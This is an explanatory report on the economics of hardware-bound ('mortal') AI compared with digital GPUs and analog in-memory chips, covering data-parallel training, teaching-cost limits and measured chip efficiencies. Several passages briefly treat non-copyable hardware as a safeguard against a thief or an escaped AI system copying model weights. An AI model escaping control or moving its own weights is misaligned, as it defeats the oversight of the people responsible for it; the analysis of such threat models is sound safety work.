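By the time analog machines arrive, the digital machines they compete with will be better than today's. Epoch estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, digital chips become 5.4 times as efficient in five years.

An analog design that is 10 times as efficient as today's digital chips would be only 1.9 times as efficient as its digital competitors if it took five years to reach the market, and slightly less efficient than them if it took seven. A design with a 100-fold advantage today would still be about 19 times as efficient after five years and 3.5 times as efficient after ten. Digital progress may slow down, and analog designs may improve too. But a new kind of hardware usually takes years to develop, so a 10-fold advantage today could mostly disappear before the design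 reaches the market.

Operators with enough power will also care more about a chip's price than about its energy use. Mytton quotes Amazon's statement that its Trainium3 chip, which started shipping in 2026, offers 30 to 40 percent more performance for the money than its predecessor. If so, the chip cuts the hardware cost of each unit of work by 23 to 29 percent. In a center like Epoch's, where hardware is the largest expense, that saving would be more than the entire cost of electricity.

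Better software and models have saved much more energy than better chips. S&P Global cites research finding that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. If chips also improve by 40 percent a year, the energy needed for such training would fall about fourfold annually.

The gains in inference seem even larger. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy its Gemini models use per text prompt 33-fold by May 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the price of model output of equal quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, although competition can also lower prices. According to the IEA's 2026 report, the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year.

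These gains have not reduced total electricity use, because people use AI more and for more demanding tasks. The IEA estimates that generating video or having an AI agent work through a problem can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The gains may also become harder to achieve. Mytton points out that moving computing from companies' inefficient server rooms to large cloud facilities saved a lot of electricity in the 2010s, but AI developers already use such facilities. Further savings will have to come from better chips and models, or from using the machines more fully.

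Some of these improvements would help analog machines too. For example, a smaller model that does the same job needs fewer analog components as well as fewer digital calculations. But owners of hardware-bound machines would adopt a better model more slowly, because each device would have to learn it separately.

This delay could cancel much of the energy advantage. If energy per task falls tenfold in a year and better chips account for a factor of 1.4, the remaining factor of about seven comes from better models, better software and fuller use of the machines. If most of that factor came from the models, a hardware-bound machine with knowledge one year out of date could lose most of a tenfold hardware advantage. Unless its owner had a quick way to teach it, its efficiency would fall further behind with every new digital model.

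## One training run, many copies: what is lost without copying

Copying helps developers of digital AI both during and after training. During training, many copies of the model each process part of the data, so the model learns faster. Afterward, the developer can run the model on any number of machines without training it again. Hardware-bound AI would lose both advantages, and its owner would have to make up for them by saving money on electricity or machines.

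### How copies train together

Developers call the standard method data-parallel training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains it with an example of eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. Each round has five steps:

1. All eight GPUs start with the same weights.
2. Each GPU runs the model on different text, 65,536 tokens in this example. A token is a word or part of a word.
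3. Each GPU uses backpropagation to calculate a gradient, which lists how fast its error would change as each weight rose. The gradient amounts to a proposed change to the weights.
4. The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every GPU changes its weights by the same amount, so all eight copies are identical again.

The eight GPUs get through 524,288 tokens in each round. As a formula, if *n* copies with weights *w* calculate the gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step, then

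new *w* = *w* − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a single weight, which is currently 2. One copy gets the input 1 and outputs 2, but the correct output is 3. Another gets the input 2 and outputs 4, but the correct output is 2. The gradients of their squared errors are −2 and 8, which average 3. With a step size of 0.1, both copies lower the weight to 1.7, and the average squared error falls from 2.5 to about 1.8. One machine that saw both examples would have made the same change. In a larger demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), splitting a batch of data among four copies changed the gradient by at most 0.000000015, which is rounding error.

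The method also works at very large scale. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured how fast 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs could train a model with 2 trillion weights. One GPU can't hold such a model, so they spread each copy over many. Most of the weights belonged to "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses only a few for each token. The GPUs held 24 copies of the experts, each spread over 512 GPUs, and averaged the copies' gradients once per round of about 100 million tokens. When the team went from 4,096 GPUs to 12,288 and kept the amount of text per GPU the same, each GPU kept 98 percent of its speed.

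Without copies, training would take far longer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million GPU-hours to train Grok 4. That would take about 100 days on 100,000 GPUs working in parallel, but about 55 years with a single copy spread over 512 GPUs. A developer could spread the one copy over more GPUs, but this soon becomes inefficient. GPUs that split the calculations within a layer have to exchange signals at every layer, which is fast only within a closely connected group (72 GPUs in the hardware that Fan and colleagues used). Separate copies need to exchange gradients only once per round.

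The copies can be in different buildings. *Agora* (2026) is a system for training language models over the internet. Its machines average their weights in the background while they keep training, and machines that have processed more data count for more in the average. Machines can join or leave during the run.

### Why different devices can't simply average

Averaging the settings of different analog devices can erase their individual corrections, as it did for the edge detectors on chips A and B. Even small hardware errors can make a network much less accurate if its settings were worked out for perfect hardware. *Transferable Learning on Analog Hardware* (Vadlamani, Englund and Hamerly, 2022) studied chips that compute with light. These chips contain many beamsplitters, which should divide a beam into two equal halves but typically miss by about 2 percent, enough to cause this loss of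 accuracy.

A gradient measured on one device therefore applies only to that device. The owner of many devices could still keep them all at the same settings and average their gradients. But this would train the settings for the average device, like the shared settings of Bashir and colleagues, and no device would get the specific corrections it needs.

Engineers could also divide each setting into a shared part, which all devices average, and a private correction for the individual device. This could work if they can separate what the system learns about the world from what it learns about the hardware. A new device would then need only the shared part and some calibration, so the system would be copyable with recalibration, but not as an exact file. A machine that mixes the two kinds of learning, as Hinton proposed, can't use this method.

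### Train once, deploy many

A digital developer can spread the cost of training over every machine that runs the model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at once on the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 through 2027, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. For today's most capable models, the estimate is 33 to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If one model with that training cost ran on all those chips, its training would cost about $3 to $15 per agent.

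In an essay on this "train-once-deploy-many" property, Epoch AI argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. The argument has two assumptions. One is that running twice as many copies of a model produces twice as much. The other is that a developer can replace training with inference at a steady rate, so that cutting the computation for training by a factor of *x* requires *x*ᶜ times as much computation for inference to produce the same output. If *K* is the computation spent on training and *I* the computation spent on inference, then

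output is proportional to *I* × *K*ᶜ.

Epoch's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, though this estimate is very uncertain. If *c* is 1, a developer with twice as many chips can double both *I* and *K* and get four times the output, because it has twice as many copies and each is twice as productive.

The same formula gives a rough measure of what a hardware-bound fleet would lose. Suppose *N* machines each learn alone, from scratch, with 1/*N* of the total computation. Each produces 1/*N*¹⁺ᶜ as much as the digital system, so together they produce 1/*N*ᶜ as much. If *c* = 1, 10,000 machines together produce one ten-thousandth as much as the digital system. To match it at that value of *c*, the machines would need √*N* times as much computation for the same money, which is 100 times as much for 10,000 machines and 10 times as much for 100 machines.

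This estimate is too pessimistic, because the machines could teach one another. Epoch also warns that training and inference can usually replace each other only within a few orders of magnitude, and cutting each machine's training 10,000-fold may exceed that range. But the formula still shows why a hardware-bound fleet would fall further behind as it grew.

### How much can teaching cost?

The cost of teaching can be compared directly with the savings. Let *T* be the cost of training the digital model, *N* the number of machines, and *R*d and *R*m the lifetime running costs of a digital and a hardware-bound machine. Let *L* be the cost of teaching one hardware-bound machine. If everything else costs the same, the digital fleet costs *T* + *N* × *R*d and the hardware-bound fleet costs *N* × (*L* + *R*m). The hardware-bound fleet is cheaper only if

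*L* < *T*/*N* + (*R*d − *R*m).

So teaching a machine must cost less than the machine's share of a digital training run plus what it saves in running costs.

Ten thousand machines of 100 kilowatts each would fill the one-gigawatt data center described earlier. At that center's electricity costs, a machine that used no electricity would save about $295,000 over five years. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, or $49,000 for each digital machine. To compete on cost, each hardware-bound machine must be taught for less than the sum of these two amounts, about $344,000. That is 0.07 percent of the cost of training Grok 4, and would pay for about five months of the machine's own time.

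Training costs for newer models are less certain. In Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, has put the cost of training a frontier model at $3 to $5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. The table gives the limit for Grok 4's cost and for the top of Patel's range.

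| Machines of 100 kW | Limit on teaching each, if *T* = $490 million | Limit on teaching each, if *T* = $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $490 million | $5 billion |
| 100 | $5.2 million | $50 million |
| 1,000 | $785,000 | $5.3 million |
| 10,000 | $344,000 | $795,000 |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | $345,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $295,000 | $300,000 |

In a small fleet, the limit depends almost entirely on the cost of training. In a large fleet, each machine's share of that cost is tiny, so the limit is close to the electricity saving and even a tenfold error in *T* barely changes it.

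The final training run is only part of a developer's computing costs before it releases a model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. These other costs make little difference to the comparison, because a developer of hardware-bound machines would need experiments too, and engineers can write down and reuse a good training method even when they can't copy the weights.

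The rule favors hardware-bound machines by leaving out the cost of a teacher. An owner who can't use someone else's model as the teacher must also pay *T* to train a digital one, which lowers the limit in the example from $344,000 to $295,000. But the rule as applied here is too strict in leaving out possible savings from a smaller building with less cooling. With those savings, as in the more optimistic estimate for the one-gigawatt center, the limit would rise to about $1.08 million, which is still only 0.2 percent of the cost of training Grok 4.

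#### Teaching the same machine again

A machine that lasts five years will need to learn more than one model. Patel says new models replace old ones within months. If the owner of either fleet updates its models *m* times over the machines' lives, counting the initial model, the digital owner pays for *m* training runs but the electricity saving stays the same. The limit for each round of teaching becomes

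*T*/*N* + (*R*d − *R*m)/*m*.

With a new model every year, each round must cost less than $108,000. With one every six months, it must cost less than $78,500.

Even a few months' delay in teaching would be a serious disadvantage. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023.

### An early objection

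In February 2023, a user named the gears to ascension posted about Hinton's proposal on LessWrong. A commenter, nicky, replied that the ability to duplicate a digital model would outweigh any economic benefit of mortal hardware. The commenter did not expect mortal computers to be widely useful unless they cost several orders of magnitude less than silicon ones.

A 100-kilowatt digital machine in Epoch's data center costs about $4.25 million over five years, including its purchase price. Suppose hardware-bound computing is *k* times cheaper in every respect, including teaching. If each of 10,000 machines had to learn from scratch, with as much computation as Grok 4's training took, *k* would have to be about 115 for the fleet to break even. If teaching each machine took 1 percent as much computation as the original training, *k* would have to be about 2.1. At 0.1 percent, hardware-bound computing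 would need to be only about 10 percent cheaper.

So nicky was roughly right about machines that have to learn everything for themselves, but not about machines that learn quickly from a teacher. But these savings are on the whole cost of computing, and free electricity would cut the digital machine's total cost by only 7 percent. An owner who saved only on electricity would therefore need even faster teaching.

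In reply, the gears to ascension more or less agreed about the trade-off but suggested a way to reduce it. An engineer could scan the first device, copy its settings to the second as well as possible, and then use distillation to correct the errors, which might produce a better replica than distillation alone. In the same reply, the gears to ascension questioned whether the machines needed to be mortal at all, since storing weights where the computation happens might be enough to save the energy. If so, hardware-bound AI would have to compete with digital machines and also with analog ones that are nearly as efficient and much easier to copy.

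### What would relax the rule

#### Cheaper teaching

Even when the teacher and the students are hard to copy, the owner can record the teacher's answers once and give every student machine the same recording. But each machine still has to do its own learning, and the rule limits the resources that learning takes.

Evidence from companies that learn from other companies' models suggests that this cost is still far too high. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. MiniMax spent roughly $32 million on final training runs, about 23 percent of its $141 million research computing budget. That paid for several models, including a video generator, and distillation was only part of the work. But even a tenth of that $32 million would be about nine times the $344,000 limit. A hardware-bound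 fleet would have to repeat the teaching 10,000 times, at a much lower cost each time.

Engineers could instead teach one student and copy it. *Noisy Machines* (2020) describes a method that combines distillation with artificial noise during training. The student learns to tolerate the kind of errors analog chips make, so it runs more accurately on them.

Vadlamani and colleagues made copying exact, in simulation. They trained a network on a model of a chip with larger errors than any chip from the factory should have. A more accurate chip can do everything a less accurate one can, so engineers can adjust the trained settings to each factory chip's errors without retraining the network or losing performance. The method tolerated errors up to five times larger than those of present-day manufacturing. However, the networks had only two layers and classified small pictures of digits, clothing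 and Japanese characters. On the Japanese characters, they were clearly less accurate than networks on chips with extra components to correct the errors.

These methods reduce the cost of teaching by making the knowledge copyable again. An owner who used them would also give up much of the safety benefit, because a thief or an escaped AI system could use the same methods to move the model to other analog chips.

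#### Fewer, larger machines

The rule limits the cost of teaching each separate machine, so machine size matters a great deal. For the whole one-gigawatt center, the teaching budget is *T* plus the total electricity saving, or about $3.4 billion, which is enough to train seven models like Grok 4 from scratch. If training cost the same on hardware-bound machines as on digital hardware, an owner could therefore divide the center into seven hardware-bound machines, train each one from scratch, and still break even.

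Each of those machines could serve many users. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many coding agents a computer can run at acceptable speed per megawatt. NVIDIA's GB300 system ran about 61,400 per megawatt, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. At that rate, one-seventh of the center could run almost 9 million agents. But if every agent needed its own device, the whole center would have 61 million devices of about 16 watts each, and the owner could spend only $56 on teaching each one.

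A large hardware-bound machine could contain many analog chips. Chips that hold different parts of one network don't need to be alike, since each needs to learn only its own weights. Fan and colleagues split a network across GPUs in a similar way, though their GPUs are all the same type.

A machine with only one copy of the network could not easily divide the work of reading the training data. It would lose the speed of data-parallel training, so it would have to learn fast in some other way. It would also be vulnerable to damage, because if part of the machine failed, the replacement would have to learn that part of the network again. A digital developer regularly saves the weights during training, and the software used by Fan and colleagues can load a saved model onto a different number of GPUs.

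#### Tasks that need few machines

According to the table, a single hardware-bound machine could cost as much to train as a digital model and still be cheaper overall. But most customers who need only one machine would rent a digital model rather than train their own, and its developer would spread the training cost over all its customers. For these customers, *N* is the number of machines that run the rented model, not the number they need themselves.

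The advantage of a small fleet therefore holds only when nobody else has a use for the same model, or when the owner refuses to share it. For example, a company might need a model of a single factory, or a state might want a system trained on secret material. Even then, the owner could start with a general digital model and do only the extra training, which would make *T* much smaller.

#### Scarce electricity

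A power-limited operator could afford to spend more on teaching, since doubling the center's efficiency raised its profit by $8.5 billion a year in the earlier example. The center would need about 20,000 machines, each doing the work of one 100-kilowatt digital machine on half the power. Over five years, the extra profit is about $2.1 million per machine, which is roughly the most the operator could spend on teaching each one. This is six times the limit for an operator with plenty of power, but only about 0.4 percent of the cost of training Grok 4.

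## Analog chips that run digitally trained models

IBM and other companies are building analog chips that run models trained on digital computers. The owner trains a model on GPUs, keeps the weight file, and programs the weights into as many analog chips as needed. If these chips can provide most of the energy savings of hardware-bound AI, owners will have much less reason to choose hardware-bound AI.

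### How an array multiplies and adds

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. An analog in-memory chip does this with a grid of wires. Each crossing of a row and a column has a small component whose conductance represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages and measures the current that leaves each column.

Two laws of physics do the arithmetic, as Datar and Saha (2024) explain in *The Promise of Analog Deep Learning*. By Ohm's law, the current through each component is the voltage times the conductance. By Kirchhoff's junction rule, currents that flow into the same wire add up. Suppose a grid has two rows and two columns, with these conductances in microsiemens:

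| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (input 0.2 volts) | 10 | 30 |
| Row 2 (input 0.1 volts) | 20 | 5 |

The current in column 1 is 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 microamps, and the current in column 2 is 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 microamps. The grid does these four multiplications and two additions at once. A grid with 512 rows and 512 columns would do 262,144 multiplications in the same step. Conductances can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two components. A weight of −10, for example, could be 5 minus 15.

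On a digital chip, fetching the weights from memory can take more time and energy than the arithmetic, especially when the chip handles only a few requests at a time, according to *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026). A busy data center can process many requests together and use each fetched weight for all of them, so the analog advantage is probably larger in a camera or a robot than in a data center.

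### What uses up the saving

The conductances never exactly match their targets. To program a component, the chip adjusts the component's conductance, measures it and repeats until it is close enough. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analog Foundation Models* that this loop removes most of the fixed differences between components, but some programming error remains. Each later reading also contains slight random noise. In phase-change memory, a common choice for these chips, the conductances also drift downward over time.

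The chip then has to convert its results back to digital form. A 4-bit converter can distinguish only 16 levels. Suppose most of the currents in an array are between 0 and 2, but one is 15. If the converter covers the whole range, its steps are 1 unit wide and most of the results come out as 0, 1 or 2. If its range stops at 2, it measures the small currents more precisely but records the large one as 2.

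A more precise converter would help, but Büchel and colleagues point out that the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with their precision. If the error comes from random noise, halving it by averaging takes four readings instead of one. Each extra bit of precision therefore multiplies the energy needed by about four, and going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by about 256. A digital circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers needs only about four times as many parts as one that multiplies 4-bit numbers. Analog circuits are therefore efficient only at low precision.

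Because of trade-offs like this, Sarpeshkar (1998) argued in *Analog Versus Digital* that the most efficient computer would mix analog and digital. It would spread its information over many wires, each with the best signal-to-noise ratio for the resources it uses. For example, an 8-bit number could travel as two 4-bit numbers on two wires, which by the rule above would take 1/128 of the resources of one 8-bit wire. A fully digital computer puts only one bit on each wire, but it needs many transistors for a multiplication that a single analog component can do.

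Sarpeshkar thought the brain probably mixes analog and digital computing, which would help explain how it runs on about 12 watts. If so, its low power use is evidence for combining the two rather than for avoiding digital circuits. Most analog AI chips already combine them. They multiply in analog form and convert the results to digital at intervals, which limits the build-up of errors from layer to layer.

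### Speech recognition on five chips

*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete energy figures. The IBM chip it describes has 34 arrays containing 35 million phase-change components in total. Each component contains a material that conducts well when crystalline and badly when glassy, and the chip sets the component's conductance by changing how much of the material is in each state.

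The team used a standard speech-transcription model with 45 million weights, which its developers had trained for digital computers. They programmed the weights into more than 140 million components on five chips, without retraining the model. An ordinary computer did the small share of the work that the chips couldn't do. On 2,513 recordings, the model got 7.5 percent of words wrong in software and 9.5 percent on the chips. The team then spread the most sensitive layer over more rows, which averaged out some of the noise and lowered the error rate to 9.3 percent. The original version had an error rate of 9.9 percent when tested after more than a week of drift without reprogramming.

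A single array reached an efficiency of 20 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), and the best of the five chips sustained 12.4. The projected figure for a complete system was 6.9, because communication used energy and some of the arrays were partly empty. Digital processing made little difference, since the arrays did 325 operations for every digital one.

With the spread-out layer, the projected system was 14 times as efficient as the best entry for the same task in MLPerf, a widely used set of AI benchmarks. The projection for the whole system combines the measured power of the analog chips with a simulation of the digital circuits that a finished product would need.

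The 14-fold advantage is also more than three years old. If digital hardware has since become 40 percent more efficient each year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, the same analog chips would now be a little less than five times as efficient as current digital chips. But IBM could improve its design too, since it used an older manufacturing process than the latest digital chips do.

Other projections are higher. *Closing the accuracy gap between analog and digital AI* cites earlier IBM work in which analog memory used 100 times less energy than the best GPUs of the time. In a later simulation, a complete analog accelerator was 40 to 140 times as efficient as a GPU. Ambrogio and colleagues caution that this simulation relied on several design assumptions that nobody had yet demonstrated. They tested two of those assumptions with their speech chip.

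### A design for attention

A language model's weights stay fixed while it writes, but to keep track of the text so far, it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. In a process called attention, it compares each new token with the stored keys to determine which stored values to use. On a GPU, much of the energy used for attention goes into fetching the keys and values from memory. Phase-change memory is a poor place to keep them because writing to it is slow and gradually wears it out.

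Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, designed a gain-cell array for this task. A gain cell stores a number as charge on a capacitor, and a transistor reads the number without draining the charge. In ordinary silicon the charge leaks away within milliseconds, but rewriting the cell is fast and takes little energy. Because converters often cancel much of the benefit of analog computing, the team passed results from one array to the next as pulses of different lengths and measured the pulse length digitally only at the end.

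In circuit simulations of attention alone, the design used about 70,000 times less energy than NVIDIA's H100 and was 100 times as fast. If attention used half of a model's energy, eliminating that use would only halve the model's total energy use. Although the design avoids most conversion, digital control and routing still account for about 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules it uses per token in each attention unit.

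To test accuracy, the team simulated a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. They had to replace one mathematical step in attention and limit each layer to the most recent part of the text. After fine-tuning, the adapted model averaged 41.8 percent on a set of language tests, compared with 43.0 percent for the public GPT-2 and 41.5 percent for a digital model they trained from scratch. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7 percent, compared with 55.1 percent for the public model of that size. The team attributes the gap to the amount of training rather than the hardware.

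### Language models that tolerate noise

Much larger models can also cope with analog errors, at least in simulation. Büchel and colleagues at IBM adapted two small language models, Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-1B. Each original model generated 20 billion tokens of text and then acted as the teacher for a student model trained by distillation. During training, the team added random noise to the student's weights and clipped the largest ones, which lets the other weights use more of the available conductance range. They then tested the students with simulated programming errors based on measurements from a real 64-core phase-change chip.

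Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining altogether by rewriting the model's calculations to spread out large values before they reach a converter. Suppose four outputs are 8, 0, 0 and 0. A simple transformation, using only additions, subtractions and a halving, turns them into 4, 4, 4 and 4. The converter then needs to cover only half the range, so it can measure in finer steps. Afterward, a digital circuit reverses the transformation. The method adds less than 1 percent to the number of operations. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, including Phi-4, by simulating arrays with 6-bit converters one day after programming.

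| Model | Method | Score without analog errors | Score with errors, unadapted | Score with errors, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Retraining with noise | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | Retraining with noise | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| Phi-4 | Transformation, no retraining | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% |

The two teams used different tests and simulated different hardware, so scores can only be compared within a row. Without adaptation, Phi-4 did little better than guessing. When Karfakis and Gupta reproduced the IBM team's setting with Phi-3-mini, their method scored 78.4 percent, compared with 79.7 percent for IBM's retrained model. Their method worked better on larger models, which is encouraging for running today's leading models on analog chips.

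Neither team measured energy use. These analog models should be compared with a digital model of similar quality, which may be more efficient than an ordinary one. Büchel and colleagues found that analog noise did about as much damage as rounding the weights to 4 bits. An operator who can accept that loss could also use 4-bit weights on a digital chip, which would reduce the amount of data the chip has to move.

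Analog errors can change a model's behavior as well as its accuracy. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82 percent of harmful requests in one safety test, but only 73 percent on average with simulated errors. The retrained version refused 81 percent with the same kind of errors. An owner who has tested a digital model for safety would therefore need to test it again on the analog chips.

Two more recent papers try other ways to deal with the errors. An ordinary language model can't revise a token once it has written it, so one error can affect everything after it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several rounds. In tests that ran partly on a cluster of 16 analog flash chips, these models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much error in their weights as ordinary ones. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation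 on Analog Hardware* (2026) adapts a language model by training only a small number of weights.

### Fitting a large model on the chips

Analog chips also need a lot of space. A digital chip can load one part of a model, use it, and replace it with the next part. Because phase-change and flash memory are slow to rewrite, an analog system needs to hold the entire model at once, with at least one component for every weight.

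In November 2026, IBM and Micron reported a chip made by bonding a layer of computing circuits onto 3D flash memory, the stacked memory used in solid-state drives (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM*). The chip holds about 4.8 million weights per square millimeter, roughly 70 times as many as the densest arrangement the paper lists for earlier phase-change chips. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would need the area of about three standard silicon wafers, compared with about 200 for the phase-change chips.

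One analog chip held an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, while software ran the remaining operations. It identified 96.0 percent of pictures correctly in a test with 10 categories, compared with 96.4 percent for the original digital network. With 100 categories, the scores were 76.6 and 79.8 percent. The chip can therefore hold a useful model fairly accurately, but a trillion-weight model would be about 90,000 times larger.

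The chip currently sacrifices energy efficiency for capacity. The team measured 4.2 TOPS/W for the array and its immediate circuits, about a fifth of the figure for a single array in the speech chip. They expect a simpler version of the surrounding circuits to save a lot of space.

Their comparison also includes a fully digital chip from 2026 that computes inside its memory, uses more precise weights, and reaches 62.8 TOPS/W. That figure leaves out the energy for reloading weights, which the chip must do often because it holds only about 128,000 of them. Still, digital designers can also reduce the distance data travels without making the weights any harder to copy.

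### What Mythic sells

The company Mythic already sells analog chips that store weights in flash memory. Its web page *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* claims 120 TOPS/W and 100 times the performance per watt of a GPU for a whole system, but does not give the GPU, the model or the test conditions. Narayanan and colleagues list 5.2 TOPS/W for an analog chip that Mythic's engineers described in 2022. The company may have improved its design a great deal since then, but 120 TOPS/W is 23 times the published figure.

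The claim of a 100-fold saving for a whole system also requires very efficient digital circuits. In a November 2026 interview with Harold (2026, *Mythic and Videantis*), Mythic's chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, said that analog handles only matrix multiplication, which is "95% of the problem". If this means 95 percent of the energy, the remaining 5 percent would limit the total saving to 20-fold, even if the analog part used no energy. To reach 100-fold, the digital part would also have to become at least five times as efficient.

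Mythic bought the digital chip designer Videantis in January 2026 to handle this remaining part. Mythic advertises technology already in 30 million vehicles, but this is Videantis's digital technology, mostly in rear-view cameras. Mythic's current analog chip, the M1, is for small devices such as cameras and drones. The company says its next one, for robots, cars and business computing, will come in 2027. It also advertises chips for running language models in data centers, but it has not published measurements showing how they compare with GPUs on a large model.

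The analog chips on sale are far from replacing GPUs in data centers, but they show that a company can program trained models into such chips and sell them in quantity. A chip maker could hardly do that if every chip had to learn its task separately.

### How easily the knowledge copies

These chips rank as copyable with recalibration on the copyability scale, because the programming loop measures and corrects each component of a new chip. In the earlier example of chips A and B, the loop would remove most of the 3 percent error from both.

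The remaining random errors differ from chip to chip, so a model also has to perform well with errors that weren't in its training. Büchel and colleagues tested this by repeating their simulations with ten different sets of errors. On a test of school mathematics, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 58 percent, and its scores typically varied by about 8 percentage points. The retrained model averaged 71 percent and varied by only 1 point, so an owner could expect copies of it on different chips to perform similarly.

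The retraining took about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs, or 22,000 GPU-hours, but the owner needs to do it only once for all the chips. Karfakis and Gupta avoid training by deriving the converter settings from the model and the expected drift, without measuring individual chips. Each chip would probably still need some calibration, because its converters differ slightly too, but that would take much less work than training the model separately on every chip.

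Büchel and colleagues also found that their retrained models run well on digital chips with 4-bit weights. An owner could use the same model on both kinds of hardware without committing to analog chips in advance.

Training would stay digital. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, explains that analog training is harder because errors and drift interfere with the small weight changes that learning depends on. This is a disadvantage for analog hardware in general, but it hinders the owner of copyable chips fairly little, since they can still train on GPUs and use the analog chips for inference.

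### A stronger competitor for hardware-bound AI

Copyable analog chips reduce what an owner can afford to spend on teaching hardware-bound machines. In the earlier example of 10,000 machines, the limit was $344,000 per machine, and $295,000 of that came from savings on electricity.

If the alternative is a copyable analog machine that uses half as much electricity as a digital one and otherwise costs the same, the hardware-bound machine can save only another $147,500. The limit then falls to about $197,000 plus the cost of programming and calibrating one copyable machine. If the copyable machine used a tenth as much electricity as the digital one, the limit would be about $79,000 plus the same programming and calibration cost.

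Nobody has yet measured how much energy a complete large language model uses on analog chips, so the saving could be small. But hardware-bound machines would have many of the same problems, since they would also have to move signals between components and cope with noise. To justify the effort of teaching it, a hardware-bound machine would need a further advantage, such as cheaper and less precise components or the efficient on-device training that analog chips running digitally trained models don't offer.

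Analog chips that run digitally trained models also bring little of the hoped-for safety, because the weights still exist as a file that can be copied. If the model also runs on digital chips, a thief or an escaped system would not need analog hardware.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building a single model permanently into analog hardware, in the hope of much higher efficiency. A factory could then produce many copies of the model, but nobody could load a new model onto the finished machines. If the developer also deleted the digital weights and kept the factory's design files secure, the model could not spread over a network. The developer could still sell many copies without training each one separately.

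## Computers that learn on their own physics

The machines closest to Hinton's mortal computers learn on the device itself. Researchers call them physical neural networks, and their adjustable physical settings act as weights. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds. Some imitate a digital network operation by operation, like the analog chips that run digitally trained models. Others use the natural behavior of a light pulse, a circuit or a vibrating plate, and training finds the settings that turn this behavior into useful answers. The second kind could save a lot of energy, because the designer doesn't have to make the physics follow a digital network's mathematics. But researchers often don't know which tasks such a device could learn, even in principle.

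An engineer can train a physical network in simulation and load the settings afterward, but any error in the simulation carries over to the device. Training the device directly avoids this, but the engineer must then work out from its measured behavior how each setting should change, which is hard. *Dependence of Equilibrium Propagation Training Success on Network Architecture* (2026) notes that physics-based methods for working out these changes exist only for certain kinds of system.

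### Why backpropagation is hard on an analog device

Hinton objected to backpropagation on analog hardware because it needs accurate values for every weight and response curve. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2024) lists further problems. Backpropagation sends errors backward through the same connections the forward pass uses, and some hardware can't easily carry signals both ways. The device also has to store every unit's activity until the errors come back, and no layer can change its weights until the layers above it have calculated their errors.

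Some analog hardware can run backward to do the multiplication that backpropagation needs. The grid from the previous section has conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens in row 1 and 20 and 5 in row 2. If the chip applies errors of 0.1 and 0.2 volts to the columns and measures the rows, it gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 7 microamps from row 1 and 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3 microamps from row 2. But according to Momeni and colleagues, most designs of this kind still calculate the response curves and their slopes digitally, so they use energy to convert signals between layers.

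### Forward-forward learning

In the paper that introduced mortal computation, Hinton proposed replacing the backward pass with another forward pass. Ororbia and Mali (2023), in *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, explain the idea and build on it. With labeled pictures, it works like this:

1. The network receives a picture with its correct label, such as a handwritten 7 labeled "7".
2. It receives the same picture with a wrong label, such as "4".
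3. Each time, every layer adds up the squares of its units' activities. The total is the layer's "goodness".
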